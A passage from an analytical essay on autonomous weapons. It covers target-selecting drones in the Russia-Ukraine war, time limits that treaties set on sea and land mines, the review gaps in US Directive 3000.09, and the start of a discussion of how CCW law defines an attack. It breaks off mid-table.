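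Beskrestnov called full automation of the Shahed "only a matter of time" in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation published in November 2026, cites Ukrainian intelligence that new drones and cruise missiles can search for and choose targets. If that is right, Russia has begun to combine very long flights with weapons that choose their own targets. So far, there is less evidence for this claim than for the V2U's lack of a modem.

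### Ukraine's own search drones

Ukraine may have let drones pick their own targets before Russia did. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* summarises a *New Scientist* report of a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode in which software searched for targets. The developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, said that anything found "in this particular area, will be dead", and that the drones killed several Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry.

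The only evidence is an account one maker gave two years after the event, and Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy also said that existing restrictions had stalled the project, which a salesman would have little reason to invent. Defence industry sources said the government prohibited AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. The same summary mentions reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles without help.

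Small Wars Journal describes the ban as covering the final stage of interception in general. This is difficult to reconcile with Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), which reports the defence ministry's statement that AI identifies targets in the last phase of flight. The narrower version of the ban, which protects people but not vehicles, fits that statement better, although its protection is limited in practice because a lorry usually has a driver.

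Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as defence minister, told the *New York Times* in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems over Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza says nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Because Fedorov is a former minister contradicting Ukraine's official position, his account is better evidence than a manufacturer's claim, but it includes no numbers or search areas.

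### Endurance, jamming or a shortage of operators

The following table puts the systems roughly in order of range. "None" in the third column means that a person picks every target.

| System | Reported flight | Autonomous phase | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopters in the 2024 test (Ukraine) | 3–5 km in about 10 minutes, then a search | The search, of unknown length | Maker's claim |
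| FPV drones with terminal guidance (Ukraine) | Up to a few dozen km | None; software holds the target for the last 100–1,000 m | Interviews with soldiers and makers |
| V2U without a modem (Russia) | 40–60 km; over 100 km with a petrol engine | Possibly most of the flight | Recovered hardware and Ukrainian intelligence |
| Molniya-2 with lock-on (Russia) | Up to 80 km | None; software holds the target for about 500 m | Intercepted video and a Russian operator |
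| Molniya without an antenna (Russia) | Not stated | Probably the final approach to a chosen site | Recovered hardware and Ukrainian officials |
| Hornet (Ukraine) | 150–200 km, or 1.5–2 hours | None, or the time after the link fails | Strike videos and conflicting statements |
| Geran with image navigation (Russia) | Hours | None in Murdoch's report | Ukrainian adviser |

The record shows autonomy extending from the last few hundred metres of flight to the search for targets, most clearly in Russian drones since late 2025, though it does not show a steady progression across the war. Ukraine reportedly had drones that searched for targets in 2023 and 2024, then mostly expanded its use of drones that stay locked on a target a person has picked. A person probably still picks the target in most strikes by piloted drones, since Meduza reported as late as August 2026 that armies had used machine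 vision at scale only for the final stage of flight.

Endurance does not explain this pattern well. The drones in the 2024 test flew for about ten minutes before they searched, while Gerans fly for hours and mostly go where people send them. The V2U lost its modem between the summer and autumn of 2025, but CSIS reports no matching increase in the strike version's range. Distance has an indirect effect, because a drone that flies further usually has more trouble keeping its communications link.

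Jamming fits the timing much better. CSIS describes the Molniya's lock-on as a practical response to jamming, and removing the modem left Ukrainian jammers with no control signal to disrupt. A closely related motive is avoiding detection. A silent drone gives less warning, and its crew has no transmitter for the enemy to find. Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets. Even with an unjammable radio, there would still be some reason to fly without an operator.

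But jamming explains why Russia would fly a drone without an operator better than it explains why Russia would let software choose the target. A petrol station does not move, so Russia could have sent a drone to its coordinates. Letting the software pick out a propane tank promised a more precise hit, and Ukrainian officials describe the attacks as tests. Jamming is a much stronger reason to let software choose the target when attacking a moving convoy, because a drone without a link to its operator can hardly hit a lorry it has not found for itself.

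Personnel shortages also pushed both sides toward autonomy. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they wanted to replace soldiers with machines because Russia had far more men, and training on drones with autonomous features took as little as 30 minutes. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia also lacked trained operators. If personnel shortages were the main cause, Ukraine should have gone further than Russia in letting drones search. It may not have done so because of its reported ban, which would then be a rare case of a rule keeping an army from using a capability it already had.

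Endurance could matter more from now on, because a drone that nobody can contact can use any extra range to search for longer. The petrol-powered V2U flies roughly twice as far as the electric one, and if it searched the whole way with the same software over similar ground, it would make about twice as many mistaken attacks on average. Its crew could prevent that by loading a boundary or a time limit before launch, but none of the published accounts of the recovered drones describes either.

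## Mines: weapons that wait for months, and the time limits set for them by law

The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, and they can wait far longer than any drone can fly. According to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026), at least 58 states and territories are still contaminated with anti-personnel mines, some of them left over from the two World Wars. Since 1907, treaties have required some mines to contain a time limit of a kind that accounts of Russia's recovered drones do not mention.

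Mines can stay active for decades, but the law sets much shorter limits for some types. One treaty limits certain sea mines to an hour, and another limits most mines of a certain land type to 30 days.

### One hour for a drifting mine

Both sides laid sea mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Hundreds broke loose or had never been anchored, and they kept sinking neutral ships long after the war. China's delegation told the 1907 Hague conference that these mines had killed five to six hundred Chinese civilians going about their work, according to Higgins in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*.

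Britain proposed a complete ban on unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Italy proposed allowing them if they became harmless within an hour of being laid. Captain Castiglia, the Italian naval delegate, argued that such a mine could be the last hope of a weak ship pursued by a stronger one. Japan proposed much the same, and Britain accepted.

That explains why the delegates allowed a short period, but Higgins records no argument for exactly one hour. Negotiators also discussed other figures. *The Peace Convention* (1907), an August article in the New Zealand newspaper the *Colonist*, reported a Dutch proposal for mines that became harmless in two hours. Britain backed the proposal and Germany opposed it.

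An hour was long enough for Castiglia's purpose. A pursuer five nautical miles behind at 20 knots would reach the mine in 15 minutes. A mine drifting at one knot in an unknown direction could be anywhere within about 3 square nautical miles after an hour, and within about 1,800 after a day. The one-hour limit therefore removed most of the danger to neutral ships and left the fleeing ship nearly all of its protection.

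The result was Hague Convention VIII. In the English text that US President Roosevelt sent to the Senate, *Submarine Contact Mines* (Roosevelt, 1908), an unanchored mine must become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it stops controlling it. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose, but the convention sets no specific time limit for those that stay in place. Countries at war promise only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time".

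The convention applied only if every country in the war was a party, so one outsider released all the others. It has never strictly applied in any war. Countries without suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, judged that the mining campaigns of both World Wars amply showed that the convention was insufficient. However, the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval officers, still requires free-floating mines to become harmless within an hour after loss of control.

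### Thirty days, with a back-up

On land, the figures come from *Amended Protocol II*, added to the CCW in 1996. They apply to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which are scattered by artillery, rockets, mortars or aircraft. An army cannot record exactly where each of these mines lands, so it cannot easily collect them afterwards.

The protocol's technical annex requires two mechanisms, self-destruction and self-deactivation. Self-destruction must blow up at least 90% of activated mines within 30 days. Self-deactivation makes a mine inoperable when an essential part runs out, typically the battery that powers its fuse. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

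If s is the share of mines that fail to self-destruct, and b is the share of those that also fail to deactivate, the second requirement is

s × b ≤ 0.001

If s is at its maximum of 10%, b can be at most 1%. If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120. If only 1% of a manufacturer's mines fail to self-destruct, it can use a back-up with b as high as 10%.

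The back-up matters because a mine that fails completely may stay dangerous for decades. If such a mine lasts 30 years, and 10% of mines failed to self-destruct and had no back-up, each mine laid would be dangerous for an average of three extra years. If only one in 1,000 failed completely, the average would be 11 days. This calculation requires the back-up's failure rate among mines whose first mechanism has already failed. If one fault, such as damage on landing, could disable both mechanisms, testing each separately would make the mine look safer than it is. A battery is a good back-up because it runs down even if the timer is broken.

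The rule is less strict than it looks, because mines must only be "designed and constructed" to meet the figures. A higher failure rate in the field would not by itself prove a breach. The figures also exclude mines that never armed. A deactivated mine still contains its explosive, so somebody has to clear it.

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand need the same mechanisms, unless the army marks, fences and monitors the mined area and clears it before leaving. An army can therefore comply with the protocol by controlling either how long the mines last or who can enter the area.

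### Sea mines that choose a target

The US Navy's CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", is the mine that most resembles a modern autonomous weapon, but neither set of figures covers it. It entered service in 1979 and consisted of a Mark 46 torpedo inside a capsule moored in deep water. It could listen for months and did not respond to surface ships. When it detected a submarine, it released the torpedo, which searched for the submarine with its own sonar. The Navy has since retired CAPTOR. Its planned successor, Hammerhead, uses the newer Mark 54 torpedo, and the Navy wants uncrewed submarines to be able to lay it.

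Hague Convention VIII's limits on contact mines do not cover CAPTOR, which detected its targets by sound. The convention does require a torpedo that misses to become harmless, but this rule does not limit how long the capsule can wait before releasing one. Amended Protocol II does not cover anti-ship mines at sea. Only general legal limits remain, such as the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. Unless its crew set a timer, a CAPTOR could stay ready to attack until its battery failed, which comes close to autonomy with no time limit.

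The encapsulated torpedo was much more limited in area and in choice of target. If a capsule can detect a submarine 1 km away, it monitors about 3 km² of sea. A torpedo with a 10 km range could strike anywhere in 314 km², but only after something has come within 1 km of the capsule. Few submarines are civilian, although a navy has to keep its own away, much as aircraft have to stay out of someone else's kill box.

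The table compares the treaty limits.

| Weapon | Numerical time limit | Other control |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | One hour after loss of control | None |
| Anchored contact mine | None | Harmless if it breaks loose |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine | At most 10% left after 30 days; at most 1 in 1,000 working after 120 | Records and warnings |
| Hand-laid anti-personnel mine in a guarded area | None | Marking, fencing and monitoring |
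| Scattered anti-vehicle mine | None | Self-destruction or a similar mechanism, with a back-up, where feasible |
| CAPTOR | None | A torpedo that misses must become harmless |

### Whether the mines meet the figures

Outsiders find it hard to check the reliability of these mechanisms. The largest field trial came before the protocol, in the 1991 Gulf War. Small Arms Review puts American use at 117,634 mines, including 27,967 anti-personnel mines, and POGO, a US watchdog group, says all the mines American forces used were self-destructing. If those anti-personnel mines had only just met the protocol's later standard, up to about 2,800 would not have self-destructed after 30 days, and 28 would still have worked after 120.

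The Pentagon says its mines do far better. Officials cited a 6 in 1 million chance that an anti-personnel mine stays active past its set time, according to The Washington Times (2020). At that rate, probably none of the 27,967 would have stayed active. Demonstrating such a rate directly with 95% confidence would require testing about 500,000 mines with no failures, so the figure presumably comes from multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. Contractors clearing Kuwait found American mines that had not self-destructed, but that does not show how many could still explode when stepped on, which is what the one-in-1,000 figure measures.

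GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) concluded that the effect of using these mines in the war was unknown. The Department of Defense replied that GAO's draft contained factual errors and speculation. That dispute does not settle the failure rate either. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) warn in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* that such mines do not always self-destruct as intended.

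The protocol let countries that needed time to comply defer these requirements for up to nine years for mines they had already made. Belarus invoked this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Other countries never joined the protocol, including Myanmar, Iran and North Korea.

Those absences matter more than the timers' reliability. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on the campaigners' annual survey, gives 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. Myanmar had 1,891, more than any other country. The survey also found new mine use by armed groups in a dozen countries. These casualties are weak evidence of whether self-destruct timers work, because many of the weapons never had one.

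### The withdrawals from the Ottawa ban

Campaigners and many governments thought the 1996 protocol was too weak, which led to the Ottawa treaty of 1997. It bans anti-personnel mines that victims set off, however short their timers. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stocks under the treaty, more than 55 million mines in all.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Lebanon has joined, and 162 countries are still bound.

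The five departing countries cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, not new mine technology, as their reason. Governments can therefore loosen limits because they feel threatened, even if their weapons have not improved.

All five are parties to Amended Protocol II, so they must still meet the 30-day and 120-day limits if they scatter anti-personnel mines. Ukraine and Russia are also parties. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports signs that Ukraine has used drones to lay mines. A drone is an aircraft, so mines it drops should need both mechanisms.

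The total ban thus lost members under pressure, while the weaker rule kept its members. One reason may be that the weaker rule places fewer limits on an army that wants to use mines. It was also tested less, because a state does not have to leave a treaty that still permits the weapon it wants.

### What changed in American policy

The United States never joined the Ottawa treaty and sets its own rules on mines, some of which have changed between administrations. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) required every activated mine to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up in case self-destruction failed. This requirement is broader than the protocol's because it covers anti-vehicle mines. The policy set no geographic limits and let combatant commanders, the officers in charge of American forces in each region, approve use. In 2022 the Biden administration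 restricted anti-personnel mines to the defence of South Korea.

In December 2025 the Pentagon, now the Department of War (2025), reversed this with an interim policy. The policy again sets no geographic limits and lets combatant commanders approve the use of mines for "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". It keeps the 30-day limit and the back-up.

The limit on area disappeared, came back and disappeared again within six years, while the limit on time stayed the same. One likely reason is that the timer is part of the mine. A president can sign a memo to change where soldiers may use a mine, but a longer timer would require new or modified weapons.

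The new text is slightly looser even on time. The 2020 policy noted that some mines would self-destruct sooner, such as after two or 48 hours, but the 2025 policy omits this. The Pentagon had also been scrapping its old mines without timers. It now scraps only those that are inoperable or unsafe, though it still promises not to use the old ones in combat. The memo ordered a permanent policy within 90 days, but its list of what to include does not mention the 30-day limit.

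The United States then apparently used mines in the war with Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which four munitions experts identified American BLU-91/B anti-vehicle mines in a residential area outside Shiraz, about three miles from a missile site. US Central Command declined to comment, according to CBS News. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) later reported on an Air Force photograph from 2 April.

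The mines were probably meant for mobile missile launchers, which LOCAAS was also supposed to hunt. A mine can wait on the road until a launcher drives past, so it does not have to search for one. Altman and colleagues argued that missile bases have large closed perimeters, where mines would endanger few civilians, but the photographed mines lay in a village.

These mines can self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and the longest setting is half the American limit. Self-destruction protects people who come later, but it can endanger anyone nearby when the mine explodes. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that a mine could detonate spontaneously near someone who did not know it was there.

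### Why a number was possible for mines

Amended Protocol II is the best evidence so far against a ratchet, because states agreed to shorten how long a mine may remain active, even though mines could remain active for decades. The states had three advantages, which apply only in part to flying weapons.

The first was a suitable mechanism. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* describes self-destruction and self-deactivation as developing alongside scatterable mines, so the negotiators could require something that manufacturers already knew how to build. This carries over well to loitering munitions, which already contain clocks. If the timer fails, a loitering munition still runs out of fuel within hours, whereas a failed mine can stay active for decades. If munitions with nine hours of fuel have a one-hour limit and 1% of their timers fail, each failure adds at most eight hours,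 which averages out to about five minutes per munition.

A timer is also easier to test than target recognition. Mud, cold or a hard landing may affect it, but its failure rate does not depend on how many tractors or other civilian vehicles are nearby. But a drone's time limit is probably a software setting, which a crew could change in minutes and an investigator might not be able to read afterwards. A manufacturer could store the maximum in a separate circuit that the crew cannot alter, which would be closer to how a mine works.

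The second advantage was visible harm. A mine that kills a farmer ten years after a war plainly no longer has a military use, and campaigners can count such deaths. When a drone attacks the wrong lorry in its eighth hour of flight, the attack is one of many strikes in an ongoing war. Investigators may also need the drone's computer to find out whether a person chose the target, as the Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia showed. Pressure for a limit will therefore probably build more slowly than it did for mines.

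The third was that the limits were only a small military disadvantage. An army that wants to advance has its own reason to want its mines to expire. Small Arms Review cites GAO's finding that some American commanders in 1991 were reluctant to use mines because mines restricted mobility and endangered their own troops. A 30-day limit also demanded little of the United States when the longest setting on its air-dropped mines was 15 days. A limit set at the same ratio for a munition that can loiter for nine hours would be 18 hours, which would not restrict its use.

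Armies lose more from a time limit on anti-vehicle mines, because they want these mines to block roads and borders for long periods. When states discussed new rules for the mines in 2006, a paper from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed their "active life" among the most controversial issues, and the talks produced no binding limit. Loitering munitions are probably closer to this case, because their buyers pay for extra search time.

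### The objection that a mine stays put

A mine stays in one place, so a 30-day limit confines its danger to 30 days on a known patch of ground. A drone covers new ground as it flies, so a faster model or one with a longer sensor range can search a larger area within the same time limit. A drone that scans a strip 3 km wide at 100 km/h can search 300 km² in an hour, more than five of the smallest standard kill boxes. At twice the speed, it could search 600 km² in the same hour. This is a good reason not to copy the time limits for mines, and to limit area as well as time, as some proposals in the Geneva talks would.

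A drone's mobility is a poor reason to exempt it from a time limit, because the law on mines has set the strictest time limits where lawmakers could not rely on a fixed position. The 1907 rules set a time limit for drifting mines but not for anchored ones. The 1996 rules required timers on scattered mines but not on mines behind a guarded fence. An autonomous drone is much more like a drifting mine than an anchored one.

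The 1907 rule also measured its time limit from the moment the person who laid the mine lost control of it. A drone's time limit could similarly start when its radio link fails, or when jamming stops it from knowing its position. A timer would still work in the second case, though a programmed boundary may not. At 100 km/h and without wind, a drone can stray at most 17 km from its last known position if it must stop attacking after ten minutes, and at most 100 km if it has an hour.

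## The US directive on autonomy in weapons: a limit tied to the commander's intention

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule for drones and missiles that choose their own targets, ties the time limit to what the commander intends. Unlike the treaties on mines, it sets no figures in hours or days. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. Neither version covers mines, so a CAPTOR mine that waits for months before releasing its torpedo would presumably fall outside both.

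The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats explained in 2016 that this standard was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive is often mistaken for a ban, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that it doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears in neither version of the directive.

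### What the two versions require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires weapons to complete engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or seek further input from a human operator before continuing. The revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps this rule and extends it to "geographic area" and other relevant constraints.

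The 2023 wording adds that the drone must stay inside the area the commander intended. This closes a gap, because a limit on time alone does not stop a faster drone from searching more ground.

The 2023 directive also loosened the rule slightly by requiring testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons would behave this way, rather than to "ensure" it, as the 2012 version had. The newer wording is more realistic, because no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon never fails, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

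### Whether the rule excludes an unlimited search

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, analysed its successor for CNAS in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He takes the new version to mean that the Pentagon cannot field weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, similarly wrote to the defence secretary that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons are "geographically delimited in use".

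This reading is sound as a design rule. A munition with no clock and no way to stay within a boundary would keep attacking after the commander wanted it to stop, so it would fail the test.

The directive is much weaker as a limit on the size of the window, because it sets no maximum. It allows a commander to intend a one-hour search of 100 km² or a nine-hour search of 2,700 km². If the commander intends the munition to search anywhere it can reach until its fuel runs out, then its fuel and range are the intended limits, and the munition complies with them even though its autonomy is open-ended. The directive also does not require commanders to write down the window they intend, so an investigator might have trouble showing that a weapon had exceeded it.

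Another provision indirectly limits where and for how long a weapon can search. It requires combatant commanders to use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, training and approval. If the Pentagon had tested and approved a munition only for one-hour searches over desert, a commander could not decide alone to send it over a town for nine hours. But the Pentagon can extend this limit by testing and approving longer searches.

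The meaning of "engagement" is also uncertain, because neither version defines the word by itself. Both describe autonomous weapons as able to "select and engage targets", which suggests that an engagement begins once the weapon has selected a target. If so, the clause limits only the final attack, not the hours of searching before it. The 2023 addition makes this narrow reading less plausible, because a dive that lasts a few seconds hardly needs a limit on area. Scharre's reading depends on the broader meaning, which is probably the intended one.

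### When the weapon cannot reach its operator

A weapon that is out of contact cannot obtain input, so if it cannot keep within the intended time and area, it must end the engagement. An instruction loaded before launch does not seem to count, because the directive requires "additional" input before the weapon continues.

But losing the link does not trigger this duty. If a commander intended a nine-hour search and the link fails after one hour, the weapon can search for the remaining eight and still comply. The weapon has to stop or seek operator input less often when the commander's original intention covers a longer time or a larger area.

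The weapon also has to detect that it has reached a limit. When the limit is a geographic boundary, jamming satellite navigation can prevent this. The 2023 text requires testing against "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which should include such jamming.

The 2012 version had a more specific rule about lost links for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Those on uncrewed platforms had to be designed not to select new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version drops this rule.

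Dropping the explicit lost-link requirement may make little practical difference. The new version treats a weapon as semi-autonomous for review purposes only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. A drone programmed to start searching when its link fails has such a mode, so it would need senior approval. The 2012 rules also let senior officials approve weapons that did not meet the conditions for exemption. But testers no longer have an explicit requirement to check how a weapon behaves when it loses its link.

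A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the important human judgement comes before launch, and that autonomous weapons are increasingly necessary because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. This is a fair description of the directive's approach. Much then depends on how long a period and how large an area the commander has in mind at launch, which the directive leaves open.

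### Who reviews a weapon, and who can skip the review

Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group from across the Pentagon collects information for them. Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that the senior reviewers are still "ultimately making the call".

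Before development, the reviewers must verify that the design can keep engagements within the intended time and area, and that the plan for using the weapon accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. The checklist for fielding covers test results, training, safety and a full legal review, but does not repeat the item on time and area. The reviewers therefore check that limit explicitly only at the design stage, and before fielding they would see how well it works only through the general test results.

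The 2023 version exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, and that target objects, not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

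The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels was new in 2023. A crewless ship might patrol for months, and its defensive weapon could stay active for as long as an operator was able to intervene, so the defensive exemptions may be less narrow in time and area than they sound. A munition like the Harpy, which searches for radars without supervision, fits none of the exemptions and would need both approvals.

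The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 clause listed three officials, joined by "and", who could request a waiver. The 2023 clause lists four, joined by "or", so a request from any one of them is enough. The 2012 clause also barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 clause omits that exception, but a separate provision still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

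A weapon covered by a waiver must still meet the general requirement to keep within the intended time and area, but senior officials do not check that it can. The clause sets no expiry date for waivers.

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the review is, including how often reviewers have refused a weapon or made its sponsors accept a smaller search area.

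### Whether a longer-flying version needs a new review

Under the 2023 directive, a new version of an approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, and so fall outside the scope of the approval. The list does not include endurance, range or sensor coverage.

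The table applies the list to some possible changes. In each case the difference would also have to be substantial.

| Change to an approved munition | Listed ground for a new review |
|---|---|
| Larger fuel tank, with the same software, targets and region | None |
| Sensor that covers a wider strip, with the same software | None |
| New type of sensor that needs new recognition software | Algorithms |
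| Longer flights that take it from desert to towns | Operating environments |
| Vehicles added to a target list of radars | Targets |
| Use against an enemy with new decoys | Expected countermeasures |

Greater endurance therefore triggers a review only when it leads to a listed change. This could happen often, since a weapon that flies further is more likely to reach a different kind of place. But a munition's search area could grow from 100 km² of desert to 2,700 km² of similar desert without any listed change. At the error rate used in the LOCAAS examples, a mistaken attack would then go from unlikely to likely where real targets are scarce.

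The rule works better for gradual changes to targets than for gradual increases in endurance. Reviewers compare each new version with the weapon they approved, not with the previous upgrade, so a series of small additions to the target list should eventually count as substantial, but increases in endurance do not, however many there are. If reviewers approve a munition that searches for one hour, and four upgrades each increase its endurance by half, the last version searches for just over five hours and may never have returned to them for review.

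Reviewers could prevent this by writing a maximum search time into the original approval. A version that flies longer would then arguably have a different "mission set". This would depend on the wording of the approvals, which the Pentagon does not publish, and on whether the armed service that owns the weapon agreed that the difference was substantial. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when a service or agency asks. The directive requires officials to document a decision that a weapon falls under one of the four exemptions, but not a decision that an earlier approval covers an upgrade.

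A longer-flying version would still face some scrutiny. The directive requires appropriate testing of later changes, and monitoring to identify when a new design or environment calls for more testing. Testers can check whether the munition still works as designed after five hours, but it is not their job to decide whether anyone should let it search for that long. As written, the directive can therefore slow the expansion of time and area but not prevent it.

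### How a missile can gain range and stay exempt

The directive does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, and a longer range can make a weapon fit that category less well without changing its label. The category includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch, if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it can sense when it switches on. The definition sets no minimum for that probability.

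In the TASM calculations, the area where the target ship could be grows from 41 square nautical miles on a 60-mile shot to 2,827 on a 500-mile shot. If other ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 1,000 square nautical miles, the chance that none are in that area falls from 96% to 6%. The crew might have followed the best available procedure for both shots, so the missile could count as semi-autonomous in either case. A data link or better target recognition would reduce the risk of hitting the wrong ship, but the directive's definition requires neither.

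The 2023 version is stricter about what an operator can select. An operator may choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class of target or a particular model does not qualify. This resolves the ambiguity that Scharre found in Lockheed Martin's phrase "predefined target". LRASM is semi-autonomous if the crew launching it picks one ship, but it would be an autonomous weapon and need senior approval if they could launch it against any ship of a certain class.

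Tan argues that the category is still unclear. His example is a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and Tan doubts whether the drones would be allowed to hunt for them one by one. At 30 km/h, each tank could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 km², and other tanks may have driven into it.

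### The order to rewrite the directive

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took this to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

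On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The 2012 version already required the Pentagon to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years, so CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* is not quite right to call this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The new cycle is much shorter, and its stated purpose is to account for the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

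An annual review could tighten or loosen the limits, but the rest of the memorandum suggests that loosening is more likely. It also directs the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Small Wars Journal. This is some of the clearest evidence that a government wants its rules to change as weapons become more capable, although it does not show that commanders have received wider windows.

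In a letter dated 12 June, Gallego warned that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by withdrawing access to their bases. Tan wrote on 24 July that the Pentagon should use the revision to clarify its definitions, including how tightly an operator must define a target group. Neither asked for a maximum search time or area.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Meanwhile, it has reorganised to field such weapons faster. In July Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*), and in September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo's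 mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, is about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers.

Congress may make the existing review harder to remove. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the review into law. According to Liang, the bill would also require that people be able to supervise the weapons and intervene in or end an attack, and that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

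If the supervision requirement applied throughout a flight, it would restrict long searches more than the directive does, because a munition beyond radio contact could not meet it. But Liang reports that DOT&E, the office that would oversee testing, faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds. None of the provisions Liang describes sets a maximum time or area, so a supervised weapon could still search for as long as its commander intended.

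## The Geneva talks: how long one attack can last, and whether duration and area should be limited

The Pentagon's directive binds only the United States, but the 128 states that belong to the CCW have spent years in Geneva discussing rules that could apply to all of them, including limits on how long and over what area an autonomous weapon may operate. Part of the case for these limits is that existing law doesn't settle how much searching and striking can count as one attack.

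### What the law means by an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks in Article 49 as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Many of its rules protecting civilians apply to each attack. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those likely to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected.

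Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

None of these articles limits how long an attack may last or how much ground it may cover. The lack of a limit can decide the outcome of the legal test when a drone searches for nine hours, though it hardly matters when a soldier fires a rifle.

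Suppose a reusable drone with several missiles spends eight hours over desert and one hour over the edge of a town, hunting for missile launchers. Suppose also that the commander would accept up to one civilian death for each launcher destroyed. The law sets no such ratio, and the expected results in this table are invented:

| Part of the flight | Launchers destroyed | Civilian deaths | Deaths per launcher |
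|---|---|---|---|
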